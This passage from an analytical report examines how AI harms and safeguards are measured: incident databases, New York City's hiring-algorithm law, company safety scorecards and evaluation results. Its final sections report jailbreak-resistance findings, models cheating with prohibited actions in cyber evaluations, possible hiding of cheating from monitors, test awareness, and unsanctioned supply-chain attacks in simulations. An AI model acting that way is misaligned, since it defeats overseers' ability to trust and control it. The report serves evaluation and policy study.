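The true number of missing events is 1,480, ten times the estimate, for two reasons. First, the wide coverage of some events increases the overlap, which makes each database look more complete than it is. If the press had covered all 800 reported events equally, the expected overlap would have been 150 and the estimated total would have been 800. Second, even that total would include only events in the news, because neither database contains any information about the other 1,200.

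The problem is most extreme for the MIT tracker, which copies AIID's events. The two therefore overlap almost completely, and the formula would imply that AIID had missed almost nothing.

Matching errors can have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If analysts recognised only 60 of the 180 shared events, perhaps because the databases described them differently, the estimate would be 2,000. That would be correct, but only because two errors cancelled out. A more reliable estimate would need a second source that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator, with enough detail to identify the same event in both sources.

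### Phases of harm and a common reporting form

The research group MIT FutureTech, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and AIID are working on a way to interpret incidents without relying on raw counts. Santoro, who advises the project, says it sorts types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, by estimating factors such as the rate of harm and the scale of deployment. Booth says the approach borrows from disease surveillance. Assigning a phase requires less precise data than calculating an exact rate, because an analyst may be able to tell that a problem is expanding quickly without knowing the number of cases to within a factor of two.

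The phase of a problem still does not show whether a rule is working. If a rule halved the rate of harm from voice-cloning tools while their use grew a hundredfold, the problem would still be in rapid expansion. A problem could also become endemic because use had stopped growing, even if the rule had no effect. Calling a persistent harm endemic also risks making it seem normal, and Atherton warned Booth against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

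The OECD is trying to make incident records more consistent. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most jurisdictions lacked both standard categories for AI incidents and a legal duty to report them. The OECD's common reporting framework uses the same definition of an incident as its monitor, and Sidhu and colleagues say it is meant as a global benchmark across countries and industries. Software already fills in some of the framework's fields for the monitor, such as country, industry and people affected, using up to three news articles per event. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

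If regulators adopted the same fields, they could more easily recognise when two reports describe the same event. Direct submissions could provide some of the evidence missing from news coverage. But even with the framework, people in some countries would still be more likely to report than people in others, and Santoro says neither the framework nor the new reporting laws have solved the problem of measuring exposure. The new sources will add events to the monitor even if harm stays the same, so the OECD should keep publishing a separate count of the events it finds in the news.

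## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: when the regulator's count was checked

State auditors re-examined 32 companies that New York City had already reviewed under Local Law 144, its law on hiring algorithms. They found at least 17 potential breaches, while the city had found one. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the city missed, but only among companies that had published something to inspect. Nobody has measured whether the law reduced discrimination in hiring.

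### What the law requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that uses AI or statistical modelling to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, but only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law does not apply if an employer treats the score as one of several equally important factors.

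An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says employers need not act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments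 on AI Use*.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depends mainly on complaints. According to the benefits consultancy Buck, a complaint must give the name and type of the tool. This is difficult for candidates whose employers sent no notice, because they may not know a tool was used. DCWP handles complaints about missing audits and notices but refers discrimination claims to the City Commission on Human Rights, so even a complete count of DCWP's complaints would measure missing documents rather than unfair hiring.

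### Why a missing audit proves little

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking at company websites and job listings. The study recorded audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers publishing both.

We cannot conclude that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gives to the tool's output. Two employers could use the same software and have different legal duties. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might think the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds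 no documents and cannot tell whether the employer has complied, broken the law or never had a duty. Anyone who scores companies' voluntary safety commitments from public documents faces a similar difficulty.

The denominator, the number of employers using covered tools, is again missing. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, but 6 per cent if 300 did. Both figures assume that all 18 employers had a duty to publish, and one of them attached a disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. The researchers also emailed employers to check whether they had missed anything, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

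The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. The researchers also added employers already known to have published audits, which would push the 5 per cent figure up. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

A later search found more audits but could not establish how many companies the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that were public by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Most large companies use software to manage applications, but much of it may fall outside the law's definition.

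### The results employers chose to publish

The published audits may leave out many tools with low impact ratios. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it might have stopped using the tool.

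Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. A single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500, but a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. If half of all tools scored below 0.8, and employers published 90 per cent of the good audits and 10 per cent of the bad ones, only one published audit in ten would show a ratio below 0.8.

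The audits also leave out some people whom discrimination might affect. The city's rules allow an auditor to omit a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude data from certain periods if it discloses the choice. Two auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

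### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in a December 2025 report that it was ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one issue of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential issues, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

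Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations, although it had an arrangement to do so and acknowledged that its technical expertise was limited.

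The complaint system also worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The online complaint instructions did not explain how to report a hiring tool. DCWP received very few complaints about these tools and, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), never checked whether its intake process was capturing them. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

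### Estimating what the city missed

Nobody could calculate the city's recording rate from its own count, because the total number of breaches was unknown. A second inspection provides a rough minimum for that total. If all 17 potential breaches it identified were genuine and included the one the city found, the city had found at most 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. The table shows how other assumptions change the estimate.

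| Assumption | Breaches at the 32 companies | Share the city found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 are genuine and include the city's one | 17 | 6% |
| All 17 are genuine, and the city found a different one | 18 | 6% |
| Only 8 of the 17 are genuine, including the city's one | 8 | 13% |
| All 17 are genuine and include the city's one, but both inspections missed 17 more | 34 | 3% |

The Comptroller's staff called the breaches "potential", and a full investigation might not confirm them all. But at least 15 of the 17 would have to be mistakes for the city to have found half of the real breaches. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. If the city had an equal and independent chance of spotting each breach, finding 1 of 17 would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 29 per cent. Breaches at the same company are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty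 is greater. Fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law, because one company can have several breaches.

The choice of companies limits the result more than the small numbers do. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. Employers that never commissioned an audit, or kept a bad one private, would not be included. The 6 per cent therefore describes how well the city checked the documents it reviewed. The city probably detected a smaller share of breaches across all employers, because it relied on complaints to find breaches outside the 32.

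Two inspections of the same documents can also miss the same problems. A published summary might look correct even if the employer had given the auditor misleading data or had never sent notices to candidates. Agreement between the inspections would not prove that they had found everything, and the same is true of two incident databases that rely on the same news coverage.

A better test would start with a random sample of employers, including those that say the law does not apply to them. Two teams would inspect each employer separately using the same checklist, and a third would settle disagreements. The inspectors would have to ask what software each employer uses and watch recruiters use it, since they cannot tell from a website whether the software's score outweighs other criteria. The expense might be hard to justify every year, but occasional re-inspections would still help the city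 interpret its annual count of breaches.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because the evidence would have had to come from complaints and reviews that the Comptroller had just found unreliable. Wright and colleagues say the law does not allow DCWP to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law does and that DCWP rarely used this power.

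DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it also would not commit to fully investigating the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified, so there may never be a final count of actual breaches among them.

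The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that in September the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a 1 October statement by DCWP and two other city agencies that companies cannot escape legal responsibility by relying on an algorithm.

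If these changes improve enforcement of Local Law 144, the city should find more breaches. As with a new duty to report incidents, a rising count would not by itself mean that employers were behaving worse.

### Whether hiring became fairer

Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced employment discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. This is partly because audits are missing or were published selectively. But even a complete set would cover only decisions involving the tools, so it would not show how employers treated candidates when people made decisions without the tools.

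That omission matters because some employers responded to the law by using less hiring software. One told the researchers that it uses these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others gave them up even though the city was not enforcing the law. If recruiters with an impact ratio of 0.65 replaced a tool with a ratio of 0.75, the biased tool would disappear from the audits, but candidates would fare worse. If the recruiters' ratio was 0.9, candidates would probably benefit. The public record would be the same in both cases because the law requires no audit of human decisions.

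To estimate the law's effect, researchers would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, for both human and automated decisions, with similar employers outside the city for comparison. They would also have to account for candidates' qualifications, because an impact ratio alone cannot establish discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a narrower study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them. The study does not cover private employers and has no deadline for completion.

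## Scoring companies' safety commitments and published frameworks

AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models, protect them from theft and hold back releases that are too dangerous. Several groups now score whether companies keep such promises. The scores mostly measure what a company has published, because outsiders can rarely see what it does. As with missing bias audits in New York, a score of zero can mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing anything about it.

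### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them to find faults) and to protect the model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies followed through.

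Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They considered only information that a company had published itself by the end of 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

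The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for this. Palantir gets no points and the average is 17 per cent in the text, while Palantir gets all three points and the average is 23 per cent in the tables. With those points, Palantir's overall score is 47 per cent rather than 37.

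We can't tell from these scores whether the commitments changed what companies did. The researchers searched for actions since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it had done before it signed. They also didn't score any companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. It is similarly hard to tell whether voluntary pollution programmes change what companies do.

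### From a promise to a point

One of the promises on model weights was to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". The researchers scored it by looking for a public document showing that the company limited access in this way. Microsoft scored 1 because it had described a secure research environment and a protocol for controlling access. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored 0, although it may have guarded its weights as tightly as Microsoft did.

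Companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could help an attacker, but note that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably reveal more than they do.

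The scoring could also be generous. The researchers gave Anthropic all four watermarking points by default because it made no models that produce audio or images. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on that commitment, although only eight made such models. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

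A different rule for watermarking would change Anthropic's position. Excluding its four default points from both its score and the maximum would leave it with 20 out of 26 points (77 per cent), level with Google. If the researchers had required evidence of a working watermark, Anthropic would have scored 20 out of 30 (67 per cent), behind both Google and Microsoft, provided those two kept their points.

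The ranking also depends on the weights. Google satisfied 23 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google ranks higher if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft ranks higher if every commitment counts equally.

| Commitment | Indicators | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 1 | 2 |
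| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The other three commitments | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Score if indicators count equally | | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Score if commitments count equally | | 72.2% | 73.5% |

Microsoft got a point for offering rewards to people who report faults in its models, and Google did not. That point is worth one thirtieth of the total if all 30 indicators count equally. If the eight commitments count equally instead, it is worth one sixteenth, because that commitment has only two indicators. A point for public reporting, which has seven indicators, falls from one thirtieth to one fifty-sixth. The White House did not say which commitments mattered most, so either rule is defensible.

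The gap between Google and Microsoft is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. Larger gaps are more reliable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, take the top six places under both rules.

### What the Seoul signatories published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to release details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The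 UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additional signatories in February 2025.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts 20 signatories and 12 companies with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also undated, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the 12 with published policies add up to the 20 signatories, which suggests that about 60 per cent had published a framework for severe risks.

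A framework that is still missing after the deadline is better evidence of a broken promise than a score of zero for protecting model weights, because the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks.

But the count covers only the easier promise. The more important one, not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, is much harder for outsiders to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. A company could set its thresholds far above what current models can do, release all of those models, and still keep its promise.

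### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies on judgement instead of a checklist. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff compiled evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. Each company's overall score is its average across domains, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

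| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
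| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more evidence, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not respond, so not responding could explain some of the fall. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

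Expert reviewers can notice problems that a yes-or-no indicator would miss. xAI has a published framework with risk thresholds, but the index finds no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. According to the index, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework two years after the Seoul summit.

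Nobody outside the panel can reproduce a grade, because individual grades are confidential and each reviewer chooses their own weights. A company's grade could change because its conduct changed or because the panel changed. This edition added a new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. That indicator measures a company's position on policy, and a company that declined to sign could still run its models carefully.

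The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also concludes that public statements by leaders at three of the companies differ so much from their commercial conduct and lobbying that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a serious problem for its index, which relies mainly on company documents, although the news reports give reviewers some independent evidence.

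### How a policy can survive its own weakening

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

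A scorecard could easily miss such a change, as Anthropic's case shows. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Freshfields describes without any exemption for companies whose competitors are close behind.

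Anthropic had a published framework both before and after the rewrite, so it would earn the same point each time on a yes-or-no indicator for publishing one. METR's count of companies with policies would not change either.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed the change, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse it. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after the rewrite, and its B− for safety frameworks was the highest of the nine companies. The index praises the policy's detail and its commitment to outside audits, which helps explain the grades. But a single grade that combines many features can hide the loss of the most important promise when other features improve.

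Anthropic's rewrite may not have made the world more dangerous, because if Anthropic paused while a less careful rival was ahead, the rival might build the dangerous system anyway. But a firm pledge could have pressured competitors to match it. The new condition is also harder to check, because outsiders would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was to judge whether it should have paused.

A scorecard could catch this kind of change by tracking each promise from one version of a policy to the next. For a pledge to pause, it could record what triggers the pause, who decides and what exceptions apply. The February rewrite would then appear as a new exception, regardless of other changes to the document.

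### When companies write for the rubric

A company that knows the indicators can raise its score by writing a document that meets them. Anthropic could probably have earned the point for limiting access to its weights by adding one sentence to its policy, without changing who had access.

The clearest evidence of companies responding to a rubric comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In 2023 its researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the increase.

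The rise was a success for an index of transparency, because the public learned new information, such as how much computing power companies used to train some models. A similar rise in an index of safety practices would be more ambiguous, because companies could be describing precautions they had always taken.

In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell to 41 across 13 companies. They interpret this as a reversal of earlier progress, but they also revised the indicators, scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the effort a company puts into the index affects its score.

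Comparing individual disclosures avoids much of this difficulty. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a loss of transparency regardless of how the average score changed. The rankings have also been unstable. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

A company can score high for disclosure without having a plan for severe risks. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index in 2025, the highest score ever, yet METR lists it among the Seoul signatories that have no framework for managing severe AI risks. The index covers topics such as training data and energy use, so a customer choosing a supplier might reasonably care about IBM's score even if it is little help in judging catastrophic risk.

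### Grading governments on incident reporting

Researchers have begun to score governments in a similar way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to the end of August. It places each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest), and by design gives no overall score or ranking.

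One indicator assigns each country a tier for its reporting of AI incidents and near misses. The researchers check whether the country has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and formal arrangements for sharing what it learns, and whether reporting covers near misses. They also look for published records of officials handling specific incidents since 2024, and for official responses to cases in public databases such as the AI Incident Database.

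| Tier | What a country needs |
| --- | --- |
| S | A channel, a legal duty, sharing arrangements and published handling of incidents, plus either coverage of near misses or official responses to database cases |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and published handling of incidents |
| B | A channel, a legal duty or sharing arrangements; or both published handling and official responses |
| C | Published handling or official responses |
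| D | None of these |

Only six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A. Requiring a published record of how a real case was handled is a strength, because a country cannot reach the top two tiers just by passing a law. The World Internet Conference's method explicitly distinguishes adopting a rule from implementing it. Company scorecards would be more informative if they also required a record of a real case, such as a release that a company delayed because of its framework.

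The tiers still have some odd effects. A country can reach tier S without covering near misses, provided its officials have responded to cases in the databases. If tier S required covering near misses, any country that qualified this way would drop to tier A. A country with a reporting law that nobody has used gets a B, while a country with no formal arrangements can get a C even if its officials have investigated incidents and published the results. A country that has had no AI incidents cannot reach tier A, because its officials have had none to handle.

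Missing evidence counts as a "no" here too, and the report warns that countries differ in how much they publish.

### Whether higher scores go with less harm

The best argument for scoring documents and procedures is that it can be done before anyone is hurt. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot get every copy back, so it is better to find poor security before a theft. Scoring can also identify specific gaps. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on how well its models can carry out AI research, and no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. If these gaps are real, both companies could fill them now.

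Confirming that a safeguard is missing is also more informative than reading that one exists. A written policy may not affect what staff do, but a company that confirms it has never tested for a danger has certainly not ruled it out. Asking companies directly, as the institute's survey does, can provide that confirmation, but only from those that answer.

The published results of these scorecards do not test whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, of an index that scores technology companies on digital rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements useful, newsworthy information. Campaigners may use such information to make companies change, but the finding does not show that users were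 better protected.

A direct test of whether the scores predict later incidents would have to adjust for differences between companies in exposure and recording rates. The AI Safety Index already takes incidents into account when grading current harms, so an analyst would have to remove that domain before making the comparison. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

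Testing one safeguard at a time would be more practical. Researchers could check whether companies that start paying outsiders to report faults find and fix serious ones sooner than they did before, and sooner than companies that offer no rewards. They would need to know when companies learned of each fault and when they fixed it. Companies have these dates but seldom publish them.

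## Evaluation results as evidence that safeguards work

Unlike most incident records, evaluations have a known number of trials. British government testers have used them to show that the safeguards on some newer models take much longer to break. But results depend heavily on how testers set up and score the test, and few published evaluations include a comparison that could show whether a rule or commitment caused an improvement.

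### Capability, tendency and safeguard strength

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, often with its safety filters off. A tendency test measures what the model does without prompting, such as whether it breaks the rules of a task to get a better score. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the protections around the model.

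Evaluation results with safeguards off and on can move in different directions. Suppose a developer's old model writes working malware in 30 per cent of test runs with its filters off, and its new model does so in 60 per cent. With the filters on, the share falls from 5 per cent for the old model to 2 per cent for the new one. The new model is more capable of writing malware, but a user who asks for it is less likely to get it.

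Most safety regimes do not try to stop models from becoming more capable, so a rising capability score is little evidence for or against them. Developers use capability scores mainly to decide which models need stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, treats three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and matches their safeguards to those capabilities (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A rule that made developers remove dangerous material from their training data would be an exception, because it should lower the capability itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this kind of filtering on protein models that anyone can download, and found it effective but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

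Safeguard tests are the most promising evidence of a governance regime's effect, because companies have committed to building safeguards and a law can require them. Tendency tests can also provide evidence if a regime changes how companies train their models.

Both kinds of test can produce evidence much faster than incident records. Automated cars must drive hundreds of millions of miles before their death rate can be estimated reliably, whereas testers can give an AI agent the same task hundreds of times and count the failures. For the most severe harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, evidence gathered after the event also comes too late to be of much use.

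### Safeguards across successive models

AISI's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

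That is roughly a 40-fold increase in effort, and the UK government cited the institute's findings as evidence of "huge strides". But the comparison covers only two models, which AISI does not name, so readers cannot tell whether one company improved its safeguards or the second model came from a more careful company.

AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Once an attack worked, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The safeguards delayed skilled attackers but did not stop them. Delay still has value because an attacker who gives up after a day does no harm, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

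Progress was also uneven. Safeguards on some recent models could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks. On the same model, they could be much easier to bypass for other malicious requests than for biological ones. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any separate filter. An evaluator could therefore report rapid progress or almost none, depending on which models and requests they chose.

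The most useful finding for judging regimes is that more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies put into them. If safeguards do not improve automatically as models do, someone has to decide to improve them, and a rule or commitment could influence that decision, but so could worried customers or the fear of a scandal.

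Comparing types of request might help to separate these causes. Suppose a new rule requires safeguards against biological misuse but does not mention fraud. Before the rule, experts need one hour to get past a typical model's safeguards in either area. If they later need three hours for both, the rule probably added little. If they need ten hours for biology and three for fraud, the extra seven hours are some evidence that the rule worked. But a company might have moved staff from fraud protection to biology, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. AISI also suspects that misuse is easier to block when similar requests have few legitimate uses, so biological safeguards might have improved more even without the rule.

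Hours of expert effort are an unstable measure of a safeguard's strength, because attackers improve too. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a tool cut the time needed to break a safeguard from seven hours to one, the safeguard would score worse even though it hadn't changed. Testers could correct for this by attacking older models again with the new tools.

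When AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the two figures do not show a decline in the time needed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had provided. The test prompted OpenAI to update its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the public does not know whether the updates worked.

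### Cheating as a measured tendency

In July 2026 AISI published the rates at which models cheated in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. AISI defined cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the goal of its task, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

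OpenAI released its three models one after another, so comparing their rates could show whether the company was reducing the problem, but there is no clear trend. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's rate, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 11 to 18 per cent and includes the rates for both later models.

AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. A model that hid its cheating better would therefore appear to cheat less. This is another case of the recording-rate problem, and it could get worse as models improve. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

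Two sets of tests can give conflicting results about whether a new model behaves better than the last. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra models are less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be correct, since OpenAI's claim summarises many situations and AISI's finding covers only one. But a regulator that had seen only one of these results could easily misjudge what the other tests would show.

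### Ten runs out of 122

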